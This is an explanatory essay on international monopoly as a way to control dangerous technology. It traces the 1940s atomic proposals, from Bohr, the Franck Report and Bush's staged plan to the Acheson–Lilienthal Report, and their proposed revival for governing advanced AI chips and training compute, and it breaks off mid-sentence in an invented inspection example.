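# International monopoly over a dangerous technology: the atomic proposals of the 1940s and their revival for AI

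## What an international monopoly is and how it differs from inspection

In an international monopoly, states and companies give up the right to carry out the dangerous part of a technology, and a single international body does it on their behalf and shares out whatever is useful. The United States proposed such a monopoly for atomic energy in 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union did not accept the plan, and it never took effect. Researchers have since revived the idea for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) calls the AI version an "International Monopoly".

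An international monopoly differs from ordinary scientific cooperation because its control is exclusive. Emery-Xu and colleagues list "CERN for AI" as a monopoly proposal, named after the European particle physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Yet CERN has no exclusive rights, and any country that can afford an accelerator may build one. A joint AI laboratory would become a monopoly only if everyone else agreed to stay out of its line of work or had no choice.

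The monopoly can also be narrow. The atomic plan began as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which five consultants wrote for the US State Department. The report left radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and even some power stations in national or private hands. A monopoly still requires inspectors to look for secret mines and hidden plants, but it changes the kind of evidence they need.

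### Three other ways to control a dangerous technology

A non-proliferation regime lets a few states keep a technology and stops its spread to others. The usual model is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone else. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear-weapon states also undertake to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no limit on their arsenals and no deadline for disarmament. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an AI counterpart, a "Secure Chips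 Agreement" that would build on existing export controls to keep advanced computer chips from spreading.

Verified limits are limits on what states or firms may develop themselves, checked by other states or by an international inspectorate. They apply to those ahead in the technology as well as those behind, and everyone keeps their own laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, enforced by tracking chips and checking what their owners do with them. The paper concedes that the political will for this does not yet exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic, because they find no clear case of major powers accepting comparable limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1972 convention against biological weapons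 does not qualify, because the major powers that signed it had nuclear weapons to fall back on and it contained no provisions for verification.

The remaining possibility is domination by one state, in which a single country gets so far ahead that no other can compete, as the United States briefly did with the atomic bomb. That country has control as exclusive as an international monopoly's, but answers to no one outside. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this outcome "perhaps not unlikely" for AI. It could happen without anyone's consent, through economies of scale or a technological lead that keeps growing.

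### Use rules and possession rules

Suppose a school wants to stop pupils from cheating with their phones in an exam. It can let them keep their phones on their desks to use the clock and calculator, but forbid them to look up answers. This is a use rule, which permits a thing but forbids certain uses of it. The invigilator has to keep checking screens, and a pupil caught with a page of notes can say it was already open.

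The school can instead forbid phones in the hall. This is a possession rule, which forbids having or running something whatever the purpose. Seeing a phone is then enough to establish a violation, so no one needs to read anybody's messages. But honest pupils lose the use of their phones as clocks and calculators. To find phones hidden in bags, the school will have to search the bags, which some pupils may mind more than a glance at a screen.

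Barnard and colleagues based their atomic plan on the same difference. If only an international body may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a warning sign, whatever its owner says the ore is for. A plain ban on possession would have this advantage even without an international body. The body is there to give states the benefits of atomic energy without their having plants of their own. Similarly, the school would turn its ban into a monopoly by hanging a clock on the wall and keeping a calculator at the front desk.

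Real agreements mix the two kinds of rule. The NPT flatly forbids most of its members to have a bomb, but it applies a use rule to the plants that could supply one, since it affirms every member's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Inspectors therefore have to watch for diversion, which means secretly moving material or capacity from a permitted use to a forbidden one.

### The atomic technology

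Atomic bombs and nuclear power stations both get their energy from fission. A neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes the nucleus of a very heavy atom and splits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can keep such a reaction going, so it was the main raw material the planners of 1946 had to watch. They added thorium, a more common metal, because a country that already had a fair amount of uranium could turn thorium into bomb material.

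Two routes lead from uranium ore to a bomb. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The first route, enrichment, raises the share of uranium-235, which can sustain it but makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. In 1946 the American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The second route uses a reactor, which the report of 1946 calls a "pile". As the reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can separate from the used fuel. Plutonium can also sustain the chain reaction, and it and uranium-235 are called fissile materials. Once a country has enough of either, it still has to design and build the weapon.

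A country that wants only electricity takes most of the same steps as one that wants a bomb, and the two paths diverge only near the end. Both start with uranium ore. Most power reactors today need uranium with some enrichment, and a plant that can enrich it for a power station can, with more work, enrich it for a bomb. A reactor that runs on uranium also makes plutonium, even if its owner doesn't want it. Barnard and colleagues described the peaceful and military paths as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

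This is why they classed activities as dangerous from such an early stage of making a bomb. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any one of the main problems: obtaining the raw material, producing the fissile material, or building the weapon itself. By that test, mining uranium ore is dangerous, even though the ore alone is not a weapon.

### The AI technology

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train a model, a developer runs it on large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. Training takes an immense number of arithmetical operations, and this number is the usual measure of training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Developers train models on thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres, which are large buildings with the necessary power and cooling.

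Running a model means using its trained weights, for instance to answer a question. It costs far less than training the model. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues estimated that the computing to train a leading model cost around $100 million, while a single use could cost as little as a few cents. Far more people can therefore afford to run such a model than to build one.

The weights are also just a file. Anyone who steals or downloads a copy can run the model without repeating the training, and needs only some chips to do it. The atomic case has no close equivalent, because someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium-235 or plutonium.

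Proposals for controlling AI concentrate on hardware because software and data are easy to copy. Few firms make the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international monopoly might take control of this supply chain, much as the atomic plan would have taken control of uranium. Many others could still write code and analyse data, so long as nobody could create the most powerful systems without the monopoly.

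Chips, like reactors, can be put to both permitted and forbidden uses. The same chips can train a model or run one, and a company with millions of customers needs large data centres just to run its models. From the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions. A rule on how AI chips are used would have to distinguish between the two.

### Three meanings of sovereignty

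The standard objection to an international monopoly is that states would lose their sovereignty. People use "sovereignty" to mean at least three things, and a state can lose one and keep the others.

An international monopoly involves control over territory and industry, including who digs the mines and who owns the factories. The Atomic Development Authority, an international body proposed in 1946, would have owned or leased uranium and thorium deposits wherever they occurred in useful amounts, and would have run the refineries and the dangerous reactors. Barnard and colleagues estimated that if atomic power grew to a large scale, about half of it would come from the Authority's own plants. A country that expected to run its industry on atomic energy would therefore have given up a great deal of control.

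Another is freedom from foreign inspectors. Barnard and colleagues expected "serious social frictions" if large numbers of foreigners with special privileges questioned people in mines and factories, and thought Americans would probably dislike it as much as anyone. The NPT distributes this burden unequally, requiring inspection of the states without nuclear weapons but not of the five that count as nuclear-weapon states.

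These two senses can conflict. Emery-Xu and colleagues sum up the case for a monopoly as less-invasive monitoring "at the possible cost of eroding national sovereignty". But less-invasive monitoring is also a gain in sovereignty for anyone who minds inspectors more than foreign ownership. A monopoly therefore exchanges, at least in part, one kind of sovereignty for another.

The last sense is the power to refuse a collective decision. A state has some of this power if it can leave an agreement. The NPT allows a member, "in exercising its national sovereignty", to withdraw at three months' notice when extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Five states have a stronger form of this power because they can veto decisions of the Security Council, the United Nations body responsible for peace and security.

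The United Nations Charter obliges every member to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council now has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. A decision needs nine votes, and on anything other than procedure, any permanent member can veto it by voting "no". According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a permanent member with doubts may abstain instead, which lets a resolution pass if it has the nine votes. In 1946 the Council had eleven members and a decision needed seven votes, but the veto worked in the same way.

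Two votes in the autumn of 2026 show how the rules work. In September, a US draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran received eleven votes in favour and two against, with two abstentions, but failed because Russia and China vetoed it, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*. In October, a Russian draft to prolong the peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara received three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, noted that the United States did not need its veto because the draft fell so far short of the nine votes required.

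The veto does not apply to procedural matters, and a dispute over atomic energy tested this exception early. In July 1946 Canada asked to join the Security Council's discussion of the first report from the UN Atomic Energy Commission, where governments negotiated over the atomic plans. The Soviet Union voted against the request. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early voting, reports that the Council's president declared the request adopted anyway, as a procedural matter, and that the Soviet delegate objected that it was not procedural.

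A permanent member that broke an atomic or AI agreement could, unlike other states, veto its own punishment. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The veto mattered most to the Soviet Union, which was often outvoted in the early Council. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) counts 107 Soviet vetoes before the United States cast its first in March 1970.

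Whether an international monopoly is worthwhile thus depends on two things. The first is whether it would need less invasive monitoring than an arrangement that leaves the technology in national hands, once the search for hidden plants or chips is included. The second is how much control over their industry, and how much of their power to refuse, states would have to give up.

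## Proposals before March 1946: openness, then inspection

In the two years before five consultants proposed an international atomic monopoly in March 1946, scientists and officials suggested other ways to control the bomb. They first proposed that nations share what they knew, and later that international inspectors check how nations used that knowledge. None of these plans put atomic plants under international ownership.

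### Bohr's offer of openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. In England he learned about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, which Britain had joined as a junior partner. In 1944 he urged the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, and the American president, Franklin D. Roosevelt, to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling it (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

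Bohr did not expect the American lead to last. In a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, he warned that without an agreement on the new materials, a temporary advantage might give way to "a perpetual menace to human security". He had in mind a bargain in which every nation could share in the industrial benefits of atomic energy and would accept far-reaching controls in return. He wanted the wartime allies to start discussing this early because he thought the talks themselves would build trust.

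Bohr described the controls only later, and in outline. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his second memorandum, from March 1945, calling for international control of all large technical enterprises, industrial or military. A standing committee of experts would follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls. An international security organisation would decide under what conditions industry could use atomic energy, on the committee's advice. This implies that nations or companies would keep their own plants, but Bohr did not say so, or say what would happen to American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that his 1944 memorandum also gave no details on verification, existing facilities or raw materials.

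Under Bohr's openness, states would have given up little control over their industry but a great deal of privacy. Inspectors limited to atomic plants would have had a narrower reach than inspectors with access to every large factory and military works. Bohr later called his goal an "open world", and admitted in 1950 that it might seem a remote possibility.

Churchill and Roosevelt turned Bohr down. Churchill wanted Britain and the United States to hold the bomb jointly and use their monopoly to keep the peace. When the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in September 1944, they recorded that the suggestion of telling the world about "tube alloys", the code name for the atomic project, "is not accepted". In the same document, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

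### Bush and Conant add inspectors

Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park agreement to any of his advisers, but Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, suspected that the President was planning something like it. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush recorded complaining to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that Roosevelt had thought the matter "only part way through". Bush feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary efforts to build its own bomb and eventually lead to a catastrophic war.

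At Stimson's urging, Bush and James Conant, another senior science administrator, wrote a memorandum on postwar control at the end of September 1944. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely under an international organisation, and keep only manufacturing and military details secret. According to the Department of Energy's history *First Steps toward International Control*, the organisation would have had unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world. Countries would have kept their own plants. Bush and Conant made no concrete proposal for giving up American bombs.

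Their case depended on how soon other countries could build a bomb. Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could do so in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, estimated twenty years, and so saw the bomb as a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, almost five years after the memorandum, so Bush and Conant had slightly underestimated the American lead and Groves had overestimated it by about fifteen years.

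Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the memorandum to Roosevelt, who died in April 1945. That month Stimson (1945) warned the new president, Harry Truman, that cheaper methods would probably let smaller nations, or even groups, build atomic weapons. He also warned that a country might one day build one in secret and use it suddenly. In June, Stimson told Truman about the ideas of a committee of top officials he had set up. The committee suggested that all countries make their atomic work public and that an international committee with complete power to inspect check that they did. The United States would reveal no secrets until the control system was in place. If the Soviet Union refused to join, Stimson thought, the Americans could still build up enough fissile material to protect themselves.

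By the following month Stimson was less sure that inspection could work. During the Potsdam Conference, the last wartime meeting of the American, British and Soviet leaders, he told Truman that no control organisation could function effectively if it had to rely on an autocratic state with a secret police. Inspectors depend on their hosts for entry and on local people for information, and Stimson doubted that the Soviet government would allow either.

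### The Franck Report

According to CERN Courier, the two main concerns of scientists in the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory were the possible bombing of a Japanese city and the international control of fissile materials, including how to verify an agreement. In June 1945 seven of them, under the physicist James Franck, signed what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long, and predicted an arms race. They therefore opposed a surprise attack on Japan and suggested demonstrating the bomb before representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then offer to renounce the weapon if other countries did the same and accepted effective control.

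The Franck Report described two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore, with agents at the mines, so that no country had enough to produce fissile material on a large scale. This would also have ruled out atomic power. Alternatively, the board could let countries produce as much as they liked and keep account of every pound of uranium they mined. The signatories saw that a country could then stockpile fissile material legally and turn it into bombs soon after leaving the agreement. As a possible remedy, they mentioned diluting the material so that a country would need years to make it fit for weapons again.

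Rationing ore comes close to a rule on what a country may possess, since a country with too little ore cannot run a large plant for any purpose. Accounting for the material is a rule on how a country may use it, and requires inspectors to follow it wherever it goes. Rationing was therefore easier to monitor, while accounting allowed more atomic energy. Neither method involved an international body running the plants, which might have offered some of both advantages.

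The report did not change American policy. Stimson's committee decided on 21 June that there was no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan, and the United States destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

### Bush's stages

After the war, Stimson changed his mind again. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September 1945, he recommended approaching the Soviet Union directly. He suggested that the United States could offer to stop all work on weapons if the Soviets did too, and to impound its existing bombs if everyone agreed to ban their use in war. Stimson warned against putting the idea to a large conference, where he expected loose debate and little Soviet interest.

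Truman's cabinet was unenthusiastic. The Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal, called the bomb "the property of the American people". About 70 per cent of the public opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, hoped instead that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. According to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, this hope failed at a meeting of foreign ministers in London, where the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket.

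In early November, with the British and Canadian prime ministers due in Washington within days, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy. Bush proposed building trust in stages. All nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange information on industrial uses and raw materials, while the United Nations set up an inspection system. In the last stage, all nations would commit themselves to purely peaceful use, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful purposes. Nations would keep their plants throughout, and UN inspectors would watch for diversion. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this was the first of the proposals to emphasise stages ending with the United States giving up atomic weapons.

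Proceeding in stages lets each side test the other before risking anything important. If a country refused to let foreign scientists into its laboratories, the United States would find out before it had revealed how to run an enrichment plant. But the order suited the Americans, who would keep their bombs until everyone else had opened up.

Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested that the country keep making fissile material. At a suitable point in the talks, it could announce that it would stop assembling this material into bombs, and store it as metal bars for future power stations. International inspectors could see the bars once a workable inspection system existed.

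They presented this as "partial proof of our good will", since the United States could no longer use the stored material in a sudden attack. They assured Byrnes that the only drawback was that the material would be unavailable for bombs "without a period of preparation". People now call that period breakout time, the time a state needs to get from breaking an agreement to having the forbidden capability. Inspectors could confirm that the material was still in bars, but could not stop the government that owned it from deciding to use it in bombs. The same would be true of any other country with a stock of fissile material for its power stations.

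### The Agreed Declaration

The British and Canadians accepted the substance of Bush's plan. On 15 November 1945 Truman and the two prime ministers, Clement Attlee and William Lyon Mackenzie King, issued the Agreed Declaration, which Bush had largely drafted. Its opening paragraph based the case for international control on three premises: atomic weapons were a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", there could be "no adequate military defense" against them, and "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" of their use (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment 2005).

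Without a good defence or a lasting monopoly, the United States would have to reach an agreement with the countries that might build the bomb next. A good defence would let it tolerate atomic weapons in the hands of its rivals, and a lasting monopoly would let it protect itself by keeping its secrets.

The last premise was the most controversial, as Barnard and colleagues acknowledged a few months later. Some people argued that no other country had the knowledge and industry to repeat the American work. But competent scientists all over the world already knew most of the basic science, and countries already wanted the necessary industry to raise their standard of living. The military and economic value of atomic energy also gave them an overwhelming reason to try. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 proved the sceptics wrong.

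Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that some kind of international control was necessary, which could have been Bohr's openness or Bush's inspectors just as easily as a monopoly. The three leaders left the choice to a new United Nations commission, which would make recommendations on exchanging information, eliminating atomic weapons and setting up safeguards. They did not say who should own atomic plants, and the United States would keep its bombs while the commission worked. They wanted the work to proceed in stages, each complete before the next began.

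### The December plan and the Moscow meeting

In December a committee under two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, adopted Bush's plan but made one important change, allowing a stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Nations would still own the plants, the United Nations would inspect them, and the United States would give up its bombs as part of the process. A delay at one stage would no longer hold up everything else, but American experts might now be sharing industrial information while other countries were still arguing over access for inspectors.

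Byrnes took the American proposals to Moscow, where he met Molotov and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin. The paper he circulated on 18 December left out the declaration's passage on stages. The American delegation added it in a final paragraph two days later, according to a footnote to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Third Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). On 23 December Byrnes asked the others to include the passage in the agreement. Time's *International Safety in a Package* reported that the stages would follow a strict sequence, with each having to succeed before the next could start. Senators still objected to the agreement, and the order of the stages caused conflict again once the Soviet Union and the United States had rival plans.

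The Soviets surprised Byrnes by accepting the commission almost at once. The one change they wanted was to place it under the Security Council, where they had a veto. The Americans had planned to make it answerable to the General Assembly, where every member had one vote and most were politically closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record a long argument over how much authority the Security Council should have over the commission. Molotov held that atomic energy was above all a matter of security, which the Charter made the Council's responsibility. Byrnes was willing to let the commission report to the Council but not work under its direction, because he feared the Soviets might then claim that it could do nothing without explicit orders. Bevin objected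 that atomic energy was also an industrial and economic matter, and suggested that the Council instruct the commission only on matters affecting security. The final agreement was much like Bevin's suggestion. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the General Assembly would create the commission, which would report to the Security Council and be accountable to it "in matters affecting security".

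On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) in its first resolution. Its members were the countries on the Security Council, plus Canada when it was not on the Council. The Assembly asked them for specific proposals on four matters:

- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends
- control of atomic energy to ensure that countries used it only for peaceful purposes
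- the elimination of atomic weapons, and of other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments
- safeguards, including inspection, to protect countries that kept the agreement against those that broke it.

The UNAEC could only make recommendations. The Assembly did not specify whether nations should keep their atomic plants or who should own the uranium, so the commission's members could consider a monopoly, though nobody had yet proposed one.

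### Peaceful plants in national hands

Bush, Conant and the State Department had all assumed that each country would run its own atomic industry and promise not to make bombs with it. Such a promise restricts how the plants are used, so a government could still lawfully mine uranium, enrich it and store the product. As Barnard and colleagues observed, other countries would have to rely on "the pledged word and the good faith" of that government, and on whatever inspectors could learn about its intentions.

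American military planners had noticed the same thing. In a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, written after the Moscow meeting and published by the State Department, they warned that any nation producing atomic energy for industry would be "within a short step" of producing bombs. They could see no realistic system of inspection that would prevent this.

More openness, with scientists free to travel and inspectors free to enter any factory, would have made it harder for a country to hide a plant. But a country would not have needed to hide a plant that the agreement allowed. Barnard and colleagues concluded that inspection could not be the only safeguard, because an inspector who found a working enrichment plant would still have to prove what its owner meant to do with the uranium.

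## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report: why ownership would make inspection easier

The first detailed plan for an international monopoly came from a study of a little over seven weeks. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department, to prepare an American position for the UNAEC. Bush, Conant and Groves sat on it, along with John McCloy, a former War Department official. On 23 January the committee appointed five consultants to work through the facts first.

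J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the Manhattan Project developed the bomb, was the only nuclear physicist among the consultants. David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public corporation that supplied the project with electricity. The other three were executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Harry Winne of General Electric, and Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto. The Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, credits Oppenheimer with the idea of controlling uranium. Nuclear Policy 101's lecture *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) calls him the key author.

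Barnard and colleagues had expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses. They began by looking for a way to make inspection work, visiting Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and questioning scientists, engineers and geologists. After about a month, all five agreed that inspection could not be the main safeguard and that they had found something better. The State Department published their report on 28 March 1946. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the chairmen of the two groups.

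The consultants set six criteria for an adequate plan:

- It must reduce the problem of enforcement to a manageable size.
- It must give clear danger signals, early enough for other countries to act.
- If it collapses, a country such as the United States must still be relatively secure compared with any other.
- It must develop the benefits of atomic energy and encourage research, as well as forbid and police.
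- It must be able to cope with new dangers as the technology changes.
- It must involve international action and minimise rivalry between nations over the dangerous activities.

Arms-control specialists now call the second criterion timely warning. A correct report of a diversion does not help if it comes a week after the plutonium has gone into a bomb. The fourth criterion is more contestable, because it excludes any plan that relies on inspection alone, even one that would catch every violation.

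### Why the consultants rejected inspection of national plants

Inspectors of national plants would have had to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, since a government could divert material at any of them. The consultants took advice from a technical committee under Manson Benedict, who had helped design the gaseous diffusion plant that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge. They concluded that outside checks at any single stage could never be reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

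The Acheson–Lilienthal Report cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors. Besides reading the meters and auditing the accounts, they would have to question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists, technicians and probably students worked. Ten such plants would need 3,000 inspectors, and the mines, refineries and reactors would need more.

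These inspectors would also tend to fall behind the technology. An inspector who has never heard of a new way to enrich uranium doesn't know what equipment to look for, and a government that invents one has good reason to hide it. The consultants thought an inspectorate could keep up only if it did its own research and knew each plant as well as its operators did.

Barnard and colleagues doubted that good people would want to be inspectors. Physicists and engineers who could be building reactors would have to spend their careers checking other people's accounts for signs of bad faith. The group compared the likely recruits to the Prohibition squads that enforced the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The job, they wrote, offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

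Foreign inspectors would annoy the people they questioned, partly because the inspectors would see trade secrets. Some governments would obstruct, threaten or bribe the inspectors, and others would be accused of it. Each incident would become a quarrel between states about whether one was cheating.

The consultants put most weight on rivalry. If countries could own enrichment plants, each would worry that its neighbour was close to a bomb, and that worry would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Inspectors would therefore have to both catch cheats and convince every government that nobody else was cheating. The consultants did not believe inspectors could do the latter, however skilled they were, while countries owned the plants.

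The consultants gave no calculation for the figure of 300, and most of the rest of their case is their judgement of how people and governments behave. Nobody had tried to inspect an atomic industry by 1946, so they had no record to argue from. Their claim about rivalry also applies to some countries more than others, since a state with no enemies nearby has less to fear from a plant across the border. But the technical point, that an inspector of a lawful plant has to establish what its owner intends, does not depend on those judgements.

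### A mine as a "red light"

Under the consultants' plan, a uranium mine run by anyone but the Atomic Development Authority would be a violation in itself. They called such a mine a "red light" (passage reproduced by Atomic Archive). They made the same argument about reactors that produce plutonium. If the rules restricted only how plutonium was used, a reactor's owner could say, perhaps truthfully, that the plutonium was fuel for power stations.

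The consultants wanted to forbid nations to own the bomb or the plants and mines that could be used to make one. This went further than earlier attempts at weapons control. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Geneva Protocol, the gas warfare treaty that followed the First World War, prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their ownership.

Barnard and colleagues conflate two claims. The first is that a possession rule makes evidence clearer, which follows directly from the rule, because inspectors who see a plant know it is illegal. The second is that a possession rule makes violations easier to discover. They wrote that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist at all than to tell whether a lawful one is breaking the rules. This is true of a plant in plain view, but a plant inside a mountain is equally hard to see under a possession rule and under a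 rule that only restricts use.

A simple ban would have given the same clear evidence of a violation as a monopoly, but the consultants had other reasons for wanting an international body to run the plants. They thought it would remove the cause of rivalry, since nations would no longer race each other to build reactors. They also thought the Authority could attract experts by offering scientists some of the most interesting work in the world. Because these experts would have built lawful plants, they would know what a secret one might look like.

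The Authority could also design its plants to make theft easy to notice. It might leave an ore deposit in the ground because the output would be hard to audit, or choose one enrichment method over another because the material was easier to count. A national operator would choose the cheapest method, even if that made inspection harder.

International ownership would not have ended rivalry, however. The consultants listed questions that nations would fight over, including how much to pay for the mines, which mines to open when the world did not need them all, and where to put the reactors. The Authority's staff would also have come from countries with interests of their own. In *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked, but did not answer, how anyone could be sure that the staff of an international agency would not work for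 some national government. Having colleagues of other nationalities around him would have been some protection against an engineer who wanted to divert plutonium from an Authority plant, but he could still have learned how to run such a plant and taken that knowledge home.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants wanted the Authority to control only some atomic activities. They thought a total monopoly would be hard to live under and would gradually lose public support, for some of the same reasons that mass inspection would. They looked for activities that could not contribute to a bomb, whatever the operator intended, and left those to nations and companies.

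They treated an activity as harmless if it involved much less material than a bomb needs, or produced material very slowly. They also relied on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with a substance that spoils it for bombs but leaves it usable as reactor fuel. The resulting division was:

| Activity | Who could carry it out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | Provides the raw material |
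| Enriching uranium | The Authority only | Produces uranium-235 for bombs |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting the plutonium | The Authority only | Produces plutonium for bombs |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Leads to a weapon |
| Power reactors that run on denatured fuel | Nations and companies, under licence | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
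| Small research reactors that run on denatured fuel | Nations and companies, under licence | Contain and produce too little material |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Nations and companies | Tracers are no use for bombs |

The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones. A licensed power reactor would burn fuel made in a dangerous reactor, which would produce about as much power while making the fuel as the licensed reactor would by burning it. The consultants therefore expected the Authority to produce about half of the world's atomic electricity. They also expected that the first licensed power stations could not start for several years, until the Authority had made enough fuel.

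Barnard and colleagues called the power reactors "more marginal" than the other safe activities. A large one might produce up to a million kilowatts. To make bombs from its fuel, a country would have to shut it down, clean the radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturing substance, and build a weapons plant. They thought this would be so slow and conspicuous that light supervision would be enough.

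The Acheson–Lilienthal Report expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. A discovery might turn a harmless activity into a shortcut to a bomb, and the Authority would then have to take it back from whoever was doing it. The report admitted that it could not say how this would work. A company that had built a licensed power station would presumably have resisted giving it up.

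### Licences, research and the inspection that remained

The Authority would have kept legal ownership of all fissile material and leased it to licensed users. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit its design, and the Authority would suggest improvements, issue a licence and supply the denatured fuel. The lease would give the Authority's staff the right to enter the building. This would make inspection easier because the government would be admitting its supplier rather than a police inspector.

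The Authority would check the design of power reactors more closely, and perhaps watch their construction, to make sure nobody could slip in ordinary uranium or thorium and turn it into new bomb material. The builders might therefore have to use iron or lead parts that nobody could remove. Engineers from the Authority would visit often, mainly to give technical advice, and the consultants thought these engineers would notice more than official inspectors.

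The Authority would research reactors, ways of extracting uranium from poor ore, and bombs. It would be the only lawful developer of atomic explosives in the world. The consultants accepted bomb research because they thought a ban on it would be hard to enforce and would leave the Authority unable to recognise a new kind of weapon. They gave the example of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, which were huge and would probably remain so. But their size was "not a law of nature", and the Authority had to be the first to learn of a smaller design.

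Formal inspection would have remained mainly in the search for ore. The Authority's geologists would survey the world for uranium and thorium, which would require access to many countries. The consultants hoped the geologists would need less access as surveys ruled out areas, but the Authority would keep the right to return to any region if new knowledge gave it reason to. This was a large concession for a government with military secrets in a remote province.

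The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice. If the judges found the evidence sufficient on its face, they would ask the government concerned to let the Authority in. This resembles a search warrant, except that the International Court has no police to force entry. The consultants did not say what should happen if the government refused. A refusal would have been suspicious but not proof of a violation, because governments have other secrets to protect.

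According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, Conant and Groves, both members of Acheson's committee, feared that the consultants had played down the need for inspection. Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal changed the draft to address their concerns, but its general tone on inspection stayed negative. McCloy wondered whether the plan might open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think that atomic control could resolve the basic political differences between the United States and the Soviet Union.

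### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They illustrate how much an inspector can conclude from a suspicious finding under each kind of rule.

Suppose that a use rule allows 200 atomic plants around the world, and that one of them is secretly diverting material. The inspectors have a check that flags a cheating plant 90 per cent of the time. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest plants, because meters drift and some material always sticks in the pipes. On average, the check produces 0.9 correct flags and about 10 false ones (5 per cent of 199). The chance that a flagged plant is really the cheat is therefore

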